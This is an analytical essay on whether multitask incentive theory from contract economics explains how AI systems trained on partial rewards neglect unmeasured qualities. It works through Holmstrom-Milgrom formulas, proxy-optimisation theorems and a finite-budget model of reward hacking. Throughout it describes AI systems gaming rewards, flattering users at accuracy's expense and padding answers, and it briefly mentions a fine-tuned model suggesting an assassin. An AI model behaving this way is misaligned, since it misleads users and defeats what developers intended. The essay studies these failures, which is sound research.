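# Does multitask incentive theory apply to AI systems that bear no cost of effort?

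## The economic theory and the assumption in question

Multitask incentive theory is a branch of contract economics that deals with jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the duties. Its best-known prediction is that pay for the measured duties draws work away from the unmeasured ones. For example, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the theory its standard form in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, and economists have since used it to explain why most employees earn a fixed wage and why schools hesitate to pay teachers by test scores.

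Developers of AI systems seem to face the same problem. They train a model on what they can score, such as correct answers to mathematics problems or programs that pass their tests, and the model often does well on that but badly on everything else. Some researchers have therefore applied the theory to AI. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, call the relationship between a designer and an AI agent "a precise instance of the multi-task moral hazard problem".

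The theory derives its prediction from the assumption that a worker's attention to one task raises the cost of attention to another. For example, a teacher finds it harder to spend an hour on essay writing after an afternoon of drilling spelling than she would have at noon. Nobody has shown that a language model tires, gets bored or would rather be elsewhere, so the theory supports the prediction for language models only if something else has the same effect as that cost. To tell whether anything does, we need to see what the cost does in the original argument.

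### Principal, agent and hidden action

Economists call the party that wants work done the principal and the party that does it the agent. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), gives the examples of a manager and an employee, a client and a lawyer, and a patient and a doctor. With AI, the principal is usually the developer or the user, and the agent is the AI model.

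Hidden action complicates the relationship between principal and agent. The principal sees results but not what the agent did to produce them, and because results also depend on luck, a bad one does not prove idleness. The agent bears the whole cost of its effort but receives only part of the benefit. As a result, it works less hard on the principal's project than on a project of its own, a form of moral hazard that *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes as "cutting corners".

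In early versions of the theory, the agent had a single task. Pay that depends on results makes the agent work harder, but it also makes the agent's income depend on luck, and a risk-averse agent wants compensation for that. The best contract balances the extra effort against the cost of this compensation. These versions didn't explain why real employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond to incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom explained this with a model in which the agent has more than one task.

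Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and pupils' speaking and writing in favor of the basic skills that standardized tests measure. Some opponents would prefer a fixed wage. In a theory with only one task, the opponents' objection would fail because a stronger incentive could only lead to more work.

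### Efforts, costs and pay

The agent chooses an amount of effort for each task, t = (t1, t2, …), at a private cost C(t). The cost function is strictly convex, so each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The principal receives a benefit B(t) but sees only noisy signals of the efforts. In the simplest version, the signals are x = t + ε, where ε is random error. Pay is linear in the signals, with a fixed sum plus a rate a1 for each unit of measured performance on task 1, a2 on task 2, and so on.

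The same two economists had shown in 1987 that linear pay is the best scheme when the agent adjusts effort over time while watching results accumulate. Holmström gives the intuition with a salesperson on a monthly target. If she is far behind the target near the month's end, or already past it, she does best to push sales into the next month, whereas a constant commission would give her no reason to delay them.

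Holmström warns against taking the word "effort" literally. It stands for any service that the agent finds privately costly to supply, at least beyond some base level.

Given the pay rates, the agent works on each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns:

a1 = C1(t), a2 = C2(t)

Here C1 is the marginal cost of effort on task 1, the extra cost of one more unit. If the principal cannot measure task 2 at all, the pay rate for that task is zero, and the agent works on it until one more unit of effort would have a positive cost.

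The point at which an unpaid agent stops working need not be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom drop the usual assumption that all work is unpleasant and suppose that a worker may "take pleasure in working up to some limit". The work an agent would do on a task without any reward for it is unpaid effort. It hardly matters in a theory with one task, because it does not change the best contract, but it matters a great deal when there are two. For example, teachers teach some higher-order thinking though nobody pays them for it, and a bonus for test scores can destroy that teaching. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes explain that the marginal cost of the unmeasured task has to be negative at the start, because otherwise the agent would do none of it and there would be no unpaid effort to lose.

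How high should the pay rate for test scores then be? If the best arrangement includes some effort on both tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom find

a1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + r·σ²·(C11 − C12²/C22)]

B1 and B2 are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the principal, r is the agent's risk aversion, and σ² is the variance of the error in the test. C11 and C22 measure how steeply the marginal cost of each task rises with effort on that task. C12, the cost interaction, measures how much effort on one task raises or lowers the marginal cost of the other.

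The numerator is the principal's net benefit from one more unit of basic-skills teaching. Because the agent keeps C2 at zero, a small increase in t1 changes t2 by −C12/C22 per unit of t1. The principal therefore gains B1 from basic skills and loses B2·C12/C22 from higher-order teaching. The tasks are substitutes when C12 is positive, which makes the right pay rate lower than it would be for basic skills alone, and complements when C12 is negative, which makes it higher. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), which relates this literature to reward design for AI, defines substitutes and complements the same way, by how effort on one task affects the marginal cost of effort on another.

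The denominator concerns only risk. When r is zero, it equals 1 and the numerator is unchanged. The conflict between the tasks therefore remains even if the agent is risk-neutral, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that risk aversion is not essential to their analysis. Applying the theory to AI thus does not require assuming that a language model is risk-averse, but it does depend on C12.

The MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out that, once the desired efforts are given, the formula includes interactions between tasks only through the agent's cost, not through the principal's benefit. A school may believe that spelling and essay writing are worth more together than apart, and this affects how much of each it wants. But any interaction between the two in the formula has to come from the teacher's cost of effort.

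### A worked example

Take the cost function

C = ½(t1² + t2²) + g·t1·t2 − 3(t1 + t2)

The last term gives the agent some pleasure in the early units of work, so there is unpaid effort on both tasks. The number g is the cost interaction C12, and it can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Only task 1 earns pay, at a rate a. Setting marginal cost equal to pay gives t1 + g·t2 − 3 = a for the paid task and t2 + g·t1 − 3 = 0 for the unpaid one. The solution is

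t1 = (3 + a − 3g)/(1 − g²), t2 = (3 − 3g − g·a)/(1 − g²)

Raising the pay rate from 0 to 1 has these effects:

| Cost interaction g | Efforts (t1, t2) without pay | Efforts with pay of 1 on task 1 | Change in the unpaid task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | (2, 2) | (3.33, 1.33) | −0.67 |
| 0 (independent) | (3, 3) | (4, 3) | none |
| −0.5 (complements) | (6, 6) | (7.33, 6.67) | +0.67 |

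With g = 0.5, the teacher does more of what the test covers and a third less of what it leaves out. This drop in unmeasured tasks, caused by rewarding measured ones, is called multitask distortion. In the middle row, the agent has just as much reason to dislike extra work, since marginal cost still rises with every unit of each task, but does no less of the unpaid task. When the tasks are complements, paying for one increases both.

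Suppose a unit of either effort is worth 1 to the principal and risk plays no role. The formula then reduces to a1 = 1 − g, so the best pay rate is 0.5 for the substitutes, 1 for the independent tasks and 1.5 for the complements. With g = 0.5, the principal's benefit minus the agent's cost is 10 without performance pay, about 10.17 at the best rate of 0.5, and 10 again at a rate of 1. A principal who ignored the unmeasured task and paid the full value of the measured one would therefore gain nothing over not paying for performance. If the unmeasured task were worth 2 a unit, with g still at 0.5, the best rate would be zero.

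Distortion requires that the tasks compete for something, and a dislike of work does not guarantee that they do. The objection that AI models do not mind working therefore does not, by itself, address the condition that produces the prediction.

### Total attention and the fixed wage

Holmstrom and Milgrom give most of their attention to the case in which the tasks compete most strongly for the agent's effort, where the agent's cost depends only on total effort, C(t1 + t2). In the example this is the limiting case g = 1. Without pay, the agent supplies 3 units in total and is indifferent to how they are divided between the tasks. With a pay rate of 1 on the first task, the agent supplies 4 units, all of them on that task. A pay rate of 0.01 would also have reduced effort on the unpaid task to zero.

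Their example is a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and a job with none of these unmeasured qualities is worth nothing to the owner. Under a flat fee, the contractor works as much as he is content to work anyway, and he is willing to divide his time as the owner asks because he has no preference of his own. If the owner adds a bonus for punctuality, an hour on detail takes the same effort as an hour on speed but earns no bonus, so he spends every hour on speed and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for punctuality also fails, because he would then spend no time on it. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

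The result depends on the assumption that the unmeasured qualities are indispensable. If the owner cared only about the sum of the two kinds of attention, then in the example with g = 1, a bonus of 1 would produce a total surplus of 8, compared with 7.5 under the flat fee. A fixed wage is the right choice when the tasks compete strongly, one of them has no usable measure, and the loss would be large if that task were no longer done.

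Holmström draws a more general lesson, that a principal can encourage a task that is hard to measure by paying for performance on whatever poor measure exists, or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. The principal can also give the tasks to different people. In work from the same period, George Baker found that measures can also cause trouble by rewarding the wrong mix of actions.

### An agent with no costs at all

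If effort has no cost, C is zero whatever the agent does, and the agent's payoff is a1·t1 plus a constant. The agent then wants to do as much of the paid task as it can, and the theory sets no upper limit. It is indifferent to the unpaid task because any amount leaves it equally well off, so the theory does not predict whether it will neglect that task or do it diligently. The formula for the best pay rate is also undefined, because C12/C22 becomes zero divided by zero.

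Suppose next that this costless agent can do at most 10 units of each task. It does 10 units of the paid task and is indifferent about how much of the unpaid one it does. If it instead has a single limit for both tasks together, t1 + t2 ≤ 10, it puts all 10 units into the paid task and none into the unpaid one. The incentive then completely distorts how the agent divides its effort, even though effort causes it no discomfort.

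A shared limit can thus have the same effect as a cost. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* describes the costs in principal-agent theory as a common way to represent an agent's limitations. In Wang and Huang's model, the AI agent divides a finite budget of resources among the dimensions of quality and has no cost of effort. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) keeps the traditional form and assumes that an AI agent chooses a hidden effort e between 0 and 1 at a cost of ½·c·e², where c is a constant. This is enough to reproduce shirking, but with only one kind of effort there is no C12, so the assumption cannot by itself reproduce the neglect of one task in favor of another.

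Indifference also means something different in the two settings. The theory assumes that a worker with nothing at stake, such as a contractor on a flat fee, will do what the owner asks. No such assumption is needed for a language model, because its behavior on an unrewarded task comes from its training.

### How a language model gets its behavior

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The model is a large network with many adjustable numbers called parameters. After pretraining it writes fluently but is not yet an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida,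 an executive order and a note on the calendar. Developers next train the model on examples of questions with good answers, still by next-token prediction, so that it learns to respond to requests.

Reinforcement fine-tuning comes after that. The model generates several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. The score, or reward, is an input to this adjustment, and the model does not receive it the way a teacher receives a bonus.

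For qualities such as tone or helpfulness, the grader is usually a reward model, a second network that developers train on human judgments about which of two answers is better. The trained model can then score any text. Lambert calls such a signal "at best a proxy objective", and optimizing it too hard makes answers worse.

When a program can check the answer, developers can skip the reward model and use outcome grading, which rewards only the final result. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses a simple version. An answer earns 1 if it matches the correct one after minor formatting cleanup, and 0 if it is wrong or unreadable. A correct answer therefore earns the same reward whether the reasoning behind it is clear or muddled. Training ran for 30 steps, each with 128 prompts and five answers per prompt, for a total of 19,200 graded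 answers.

Many developers add a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier version, the reference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective as the average of

reward − β·KL(current model ‖ reference model)

and gives the reason for the second term: a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In practice the algorithm often estimates it token by token, as β times the difference between the logarithms of the new and the old probability. In the compositional reasoning experiment β was 0.001. By this estimate a token whose probability training had doubled would incur a charge of about 0.0007, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The penalty has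 the form of a cost, then, though in this instance a small one.

Pretraining provides the closest counterpart to unpaid effort. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) find in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that reinforcement succeeds only if the pretrained model already gives the desired behavior enough probability, since the algorithm cannot reinforce answers that never occur. The model therefore begins reinforcement learning with habits that no reward produced, some of them useful, and the reward acts on those habits.

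### Candidates for the role of effort

For the theory to apply, tasks must compete for something limited in the training process. One candidate is the training signal. A batch holds only so many prompts, and developers fill it with prompts that produce a usable reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the software company JetBrains, describes a reinforcement learning stage in which every prompt had an unambiguous programmatic check. The developers wanted to avoid a separate reward model whose noise could swamp the signal. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) describes methods that select further, drawing more prompts than they need and keeping those on which the model's answers earn different rewards. When all the answers to a prompt score the same, comparing them doesn't show which to reinforce.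 If every prompt must have a programmatic check, the batch leaves out any quality that no program can check. But the developer allocates the space in the batch, whereas in the theory the agent allocates its own effort.

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in a way the designer did not intend, is another candidate. Wang and Huang say its forms include sycophancy, in which a model pleases users at the expense of accuracy, and needless length, in which it pads answers because graders tend to score longer ones higher. In both, the model produces more of what the grader rewards and less of what the principal wanted, which looks like misdirected effort. But some cases look more like cheating than misdirected effort. The human parallel is the Atlanta school system. Holmström recounts that an investigation there found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of 56 schools, and that 178 teachers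 and principals had corrected their pupils' answers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework allows for such manipulation, provided it uses up resources.

The last candidate for an effort cost is the computation a model uses when it runs, which increases with longer reasoning and more checking. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* gives its agent an allocation to spend on computation for each task and assumes that a larger thinking budget raises the chance of success with diminishing returns. Wang and Huang justify their finite budget on similar grounds, since every run of a model uses finite computation. Of the three candidates, this is the most like a worker's hours, because once a limit binds, a token used on one part of a job is no longer available for another. But the operator pays for the computation, so only the operator has an effort cost unless training or a setting makes the model's behavior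 respond to that expense.

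## The view that the theory applies because every system has finite resources

When several tasks share a limited resource, they can compete for it even if the agent doesn't dislike work. Work on one task then has what economists call an opportunity cost, which is what the same work would have achieved on another task. The finite-resource view holds that this is enough for multitask theory to apply. On this view, because every system has limits, a system whose reward omits something valuable will neglect it, whether or not the system dislikes work. The argument began as an analogy with contracts, and AI researchers later formalized it in theorems.

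### Rewards as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would fix the employee's pay for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Designers of rewards face similar obstacles. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to keep circling the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

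They consider the objection that an AI system needs no incentives because, unlike a human worker, who arrives with her own interests, it has a goal chosen by its designer, who could in principle give it the same goal as the humans have. They answer that the designer can only supply a stated reward. When that reward differs from what people want, the system pursues the reward even at people's expense, and they call such a system "weakly strategic". The conflict arises from the difference between the two objectives and doesn't depend on any cost of effort.

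Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then treat misspecification as a multitask problem. A robot sent to fetch coffee has at least two tasks, getting the coffee and not harming the people in the break room, though its designer thinks of them as one. Even a designer who knows that a job has several parts may be able to reward only some of them. The designer of a self-driving car can feasibly reward a fast arrival without speeding or crashing, but will find it hard to reward accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. They conclude, as Holmstrom and Milgrom did for teachers, that the designer may have to reward speed less than would be best for speed alone, and should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

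The car's tasks compete because letting another driver merge takes a few seconds, and time on the road is scarce. This conflict doesn't require the car to find courtesy unpleasant. In the coffee example, the conflict depends on the room's layout. If the path around the people is as short as the path through them, the reward favors neither. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer no model that distinguishes such cases, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which sets up a formal optimization problem, describes their work as "mostly a conceptual framework".

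### Optimizing part of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a formal model. The state of the world has L attributes, s = (s1, …, sL), and its total value to people, U(s), rises with every attribute. A robot changes the world to raise a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so having more of one leaves less room for the rest. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot bears no cost for its actions, and its objective gives no weight to the attributes that the proxy omits.

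Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly to loosen the constraint, then use the slack to raise an attribute that counts toward the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the original state could not have been the best one for it.

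Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Four attributes matter equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They represent the limits on users' attention and interface space by requiring that the squares of the four attributes add up to at most 100. The best possible state has 5 of each attribute, for a total value of 20. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. This reward is highest with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two attributes, for a total value of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start the system with plenty of diversity and well-being, and find that total value rises at first and then falls below its starting level. The same happens with every other pair of rewarded attributes.

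Their main theorem concerns how bad the outcome can become. It requires that, for every level u, the states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least u form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must either violate the constraint or make the world bad. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Without the condition, this is not guaranteed. Apart from some technical assumptions, it is enough that the value each attribute yields per unit of the constraint decreases toward zero as the attribute grows. Trading some diversity for revenue may then be worthwhile at first, but the robot continues after it stops being worthwhile.

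The proviso about the floor matters, as a smaller example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows. The example has two attributes, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero. Total value is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. Optimizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Total value therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't settle whether optimizing the proxy is harmful. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every measure of value with a lower limit, though proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

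Neth instead suggests requiring that some omitted attribute start above its floor, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the starting state. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they were. A weaker condition, that at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in the best possible state, implies only that people end up with less than the best. For example, someone who starts at (2, 2) gains 0.25 but ends up about 2.4 short of the best possible value, 6.64.

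The finite-resource view therefore leads to two predictions. The weaker one, that a system will fall short of the ideal, requires little more than a reward that omits something important. The stronger one is that the system will actually get worse, which also requires it to have started out good. A language model starts from what earlier training produced, so there is no reason to expect a decline in a quality it never had.

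Both of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems depend on the attributes sharing one constraint. If each attribute had a separate limit of 5, the robot would have no reason to lower diversity, because doing so would free nothing for revenue. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, made a similar complaint, writing that the assumptions of strict increase in each attribute "are doing a lot of work".

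Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy points to the same mechanism. If the robot has to keep every omitted attribute constant, it can no longer raise the proxy by reducing those attributes, and with a suitable proxy every gain in the proxy is also a gain in total value. Another reviewer objected that keeping them constant is often undesirable, because a robot whose proxy omits the height of a growing tree would have to keep cutting the tree. In the second remedy, a human revises the proxy at regular intervals to cover the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of the constraint. Neth replies that the human would have to measure every attribute and its contribution to total value, and that someone who could do this would hardly need a proxy.

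### A budget inside the agent

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the limit lies in the world. Wang and Huang place it in the agent, which brings the argument closer to a worker with limited hours. They start from five axioms, which they intend to be so modest that no alignment researcher would deny them:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, q1 to qN.
2. The evaluation delivers only K numbers, with K < N.
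3. The agent's use of its resources responds to the evaluation. (If it did not, training by reward would be pointless.)
4. The agent divides a finite budget B among the dimensions, so that e1 + … + eN ≤ B.
5. An agent with T tools that it can combine faces at least T + α·T(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact.

The principal wants W = w1·q1 + … + wN·qN, where all the weights are positive. Resources produce quality with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing a sum of the same kind, but with different weights, which Wang and Huang call effective weights:

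- λ·ri + (1 − λ)·wi for a dimension that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)·wi for a dimension that it omits

Here ri is the weight that the evaluation puts on dimension i. The alignment gap, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's objective, drives the agent's behavior. The term (1 − λ)·wi corresponds to unpaid effort because it leads the agent to put resources into dimensions that bring no reward.

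The agent does best when one more unit of resources would bring the same weighted return on every dimension:

(effective weight of i) × (extra quality from one more unit on i) = μ

Here μ, the value of an extra unit of budget, takes the place of the marginal cost of effort in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. It is the same for every dimension, as marginal cost is in their case of a worker whose cost depends only on total effort. This correspondence is the best argument for the finite-resource view.

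Proposition 1 follows from the first four axioms and the effective weights. The agent puts less than the ideal amount into each dimension that the evaluation omits (or zero, if the ideal amount is zero), and the principal gets less value than the same budget could have produced. The proof uses the ratio of each dimension's effective weight to its true weight, which is 1 − λ for the omitted dimensions and higher for all the others. If the agent gave an omitted dimension more than the ideal amount, it would also give every other dimension more than the ideal amount, because each has at least as high a ratio, and the total would exceed the budget.

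### The size of the loss

For example, a principal might value two dimensions equally, each with output √e, but evaluate only the first, with a weight of 1. If λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. Because output is √e, the agent divides its budget in proportion to the squares of these weights, or 4 to 1.

| Alignment gap λ | Budget B | Resources on the covered dimension | Resources on the omitted dimension | Value | Ideal value |
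|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 2.68 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3.96 | 0.04 | 2.19 | 2.83 |

In the first row, the omitted dimension gets 0.2 instead of the ideal 0.5, but the principal loses only 5% of the possible value because returns diminish. In the second row, the budget is four times as large and the omitted dimension gets 0.8. This is less than its ideal share of the larger budget but more than the 0.5 that was ideal at the smaller one. A user who replaced the first system with the second would see the omitted quality improve.

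In Wang and Huang's model, a larger budget never reduces the resources for any dimension as long as the weights stay the same. They conjecture that a capable enough agent would begin to degrade the evaluation itself, which could reverse the gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, by contrast, pushes the omitted attributes to their minimum values however many resources there are, because its objective gives no intrinsic weight to what people value. This corresponds to λ = 1 in Wang and Huang's model.

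Wang and Huang use the ratio of effective weight to true weight as a distortion index, Di, that developers could compute before releasing a model. Developers can inspect a reward model in ways they can't inspect a human supervisor's judgment, so they can calculate its weights from its gradients and ask experts or users for the true weights. In the first row of the table, the index is 1 for the covered dimension and 0.5 for the omitted one.

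The index ranks dimensions correctly when the principal values them equally and they respond equally to resources. All the dimensions draw on one budget, so a dimension's share depends on how its index compares with the others. Wang and Huang also interpret the index on an absolute scale, on which a covered dimension gets too much if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. This interpretation fails in their own model. The covered dimension in the first row has an index of exactly 1 and gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the evaluation gave it a weight of 0.9, its index would fall to 0.95, but it would still get 0.78. The index also can't be used to rank omitted dimensions against each other, because it is 1 − λ for all of them.

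*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a tool based on the index but calculates it differently. The user supplies pairs of answers labeled with the qualities they test, and the tool measures how sharply the reward model separates the two answers in each pair. A quality's distortion is how far its coverage falls below that of the best-covered quality. A high number means neglect, the reverse of Wang and Huang's scale. The best-covered quality always scores zero, so developers can't use this number to tell whether the reward model overweights that quality. Wang and Huang attribute sycophancy to such overweighting.

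### More tools, less coverage

Proposition 2 concerns agents that use tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent passes the output of one properly to the other. The number of dimensions therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. Connecting a new tool takes roughly the same work each time, but testing it with all the existing tools takes more work as their number grows. Wang and Huang expect spending on evaluation to fall behind. If it grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions evaluated falls toward zero.

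Suppose every pair of tools interacts, so that each tool and each pair adds one dimension, and developers add three checks for each tool. With 5 tools there are 15 dimensions and 15 checks, so the evaluation covers every dimension. With 20 tools there are 210 dimensions and 60 checks. With 100 tools there are 5,050 dimensions and 300 checks, so the checks cover only about 6% of the dimensions.

Wang and Huang infer from Proposition 1 that distortion must grow as coverage falls. The proposition shows only that some distortion exists, and in their model distortion can also shrink as coverage falls. Suppose again that all dimensions are equally valuable, that output is √e, that λ is 0.5 and that each check has a weight of 1. The loss compared with the ideal is 5.7% with 20 tools but only 2.4% with 100. When the evaluation covers a few hundred dimensions out of thousands, it can't draw much of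 the budget away from the rest. With λ at 0.9, the loss rises from 34% to 41% over the same range, although it would shrink again with still more tools. Additional tools make an agent harder to evaluate, but how much the principal loses as a result depends on how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behavior and how much the unchecked dimensions are worth.

### Fewer scores than qualities

Wang and Huang's second axiom allows any evaluation that produces fewer numbers than there are dimensions. In the example with two dimensions, an evaluation that produces only the sum q1 + q2 satisfies the axiom. But this sum is exactly what the principal values, so both effective weights are 1, the agent splits its budget equally, and there is no distortion. The result in Proposition 1 comes from the formula for the effective weights, which makes an assumption that the axiom doesn't imply, namely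 that the evaluation covers some dimensions and misses others entirely.

Wang and Huang discuss a related objection, that one reward model could judge an agent's whole performance at once without listing the dimensions. They reply that a single score gives the agent information about only one direction of improvement and leaves all the others uncontrolled. The principal can't tell from a single score which quality is poor. But if the score points in the direction in which true value increases, the agent needs no other guidance, because a small step at right angles to that direction neither adds nor removes value. Nobody has such a score for a language model. The practical worry therefore remains, but it arises because the scores weigh qualities wrongly, regardless of how many scores there are.

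Scoring every quality doesn't remove the problem either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to proxies that include all the attributes people care about but trade them off at different rates than people do. They prove that, when the possible states are bounded, if no attribute can increase in some state without another decreasing, then some such proxy leads to an outcome worth no more than that state. In one of their examples, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, with accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that reward both are highest when the agent gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

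How much this matters depends on which combinations are possible. Suppose people value 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. If a and b can add up to at most 1, the agent puts everything into b, and people get 1 when they could have got 2. If instead the squares of a and b can add up to at most 1, people get 1.79 when they could have got 2.24. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist but do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

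### One budget for every quality

Wang and Huang's budget represents finite computation, but a limit matters only if the agent reaches it, and only for qualities that use up the limited resource. In their example of sycophancy, factual accuracy conflicts with user satisfaction. Flattering a user with a false answer need not take any more computation than giving a true but unwelcome one. The two qualities conflict because a single answer can't both agree with a mistaken user and be correct. This is more like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's limit on possible states than a shortage of working hours. Padding fits the budget even less well, since it uses more computation. The model also requires all the principal's weights to be positive, but a principal who prefers short answers puts a negative weight on length. Limits on what an AI system can learn, such as its number of parameters, might provide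 a shared budget during training instead, but whether they do is an empirical question.

The model also assumes that as λ approaches zero, the agent pursues the principal's true objective and divides its budget ideally. Evaluation can then only make things worse, so the principal would do best to abandon it. But developers train AI systems because untrained ones don't do what people want. If training also raised the budget, or made the agent better at using it, the qualities that evaluation covers and those it omits could both improve while the omitted ones stayed below the ideal.

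Wang and Huang accept that dimensions may be correlated. For example, more careful reasoning may improve coherence as well as accuracy, even if only accuracy is rewarded. They reply that correlation reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it, as long as some omitted dimensions are imperfectly correlated with the covered ones. They give no proof, and their reply supports only the weak prediction of a shortfall. Rewarding accuracy might lead an AI system to reason for longer, and its answers might become more coherent than before. Their formal model can't represent this case, because its agent always uses the whole budget.

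Wang and Huang take the "as if" position, common in economics, that an AI system only has to behave as if it were maximizing an objective, and that their model should be judged by how well it predicts. They suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behavior with and without evaluation, and testing whether its use of tokens satisfies the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a condition that rules out certain contradictions between choices made at different prices and budgets. An agent that passed would be acting as if it had some consistent objective, though not necessarily one with Wang and Huang's effective weights. A more specific test would give the same base model more and more tools and check whether it gets worse on the qualities that nobody evaluates. Wang and Huang report no experiments and leave such tests to future work.

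## The view that the theory fails because a model is neither paid nor averse to work

The finite-resource view replaces the worker's cost of effort with a budget. A rival view holds that nothing can replace it. Economists built the theory to explain how an employer gets work out of people who would rather not do it and who have interests of their own. Nobody pays a language model, and nobody has shown that it is reluctant to work, so on this view the theory explains little about how it behaves.

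Hadfield and Koh (2025) state the core of this view in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They write that most humans have "an inherent dislike for work", whereas the reward functions of AI agents "can ostensibly be designed to prevent shirking". That would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary. Incentive problems among employees are one limit on a firm's size, so firms staffed by AI agents might then grow much larger than firms staffed by people.

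The word "ostensibly" matters because Hadfield and Koh doubt, in the same chapter, that anyone knows what AI agents optimize. They compare rewards to incomplete contracts, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did. They cite experiments in which language models behaved like textbook maximizers of expected utility, but also work questioning whether the models' preferences are stable. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then suggested to a user with marital troubles that hiring an assassin might help. Hadfield and Koh conclude that economists can't simply relabel the workers in their existing models as AI agents.

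An agent that doesn't mind work has no reason to be idle, but multitask distortion can occur without idleness. The contractor with a punctuality bonus works harder than before and still neglects the details, because a reward that prevents shirking protects only the qualities it covers.

### The constraints of the employment model

Economic models of employment include the agent's choice of effort and several constraints on what the principal can offer. Supporters of this view can point out that most of these constraints have no counterpart in training.

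*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the example of a gold mine. A good discovery brings the owner $2,000 and a bad one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good discovery from one third to two thirds, but the owner can't see whether the miner works hard. Suppose that hard work costs the miner the equivalent of $10. On a fixed wage he doesn't work hard, and the owner can expect $1,000. Hard work would add one third to his chance of earning a bonus for a good discovery, so the bonus has to be at least $30 to make up for the $10. With a $30 bonus, the owner can expect $1,500 from the mine and pays $20 in bonuses on average, which leaves $1,480.

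The participation constraint requires the miner's pay to be worth at least as much to him as his alternatives, because he can refuse the job. It doesn't apply in training, because a model can't decline a training run, but it does apply when someone sells the model's work. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that an agent that uses real resources must always be paid. With current AI systems, the money goes to the company that runs the model, and that company can refuse a customer.

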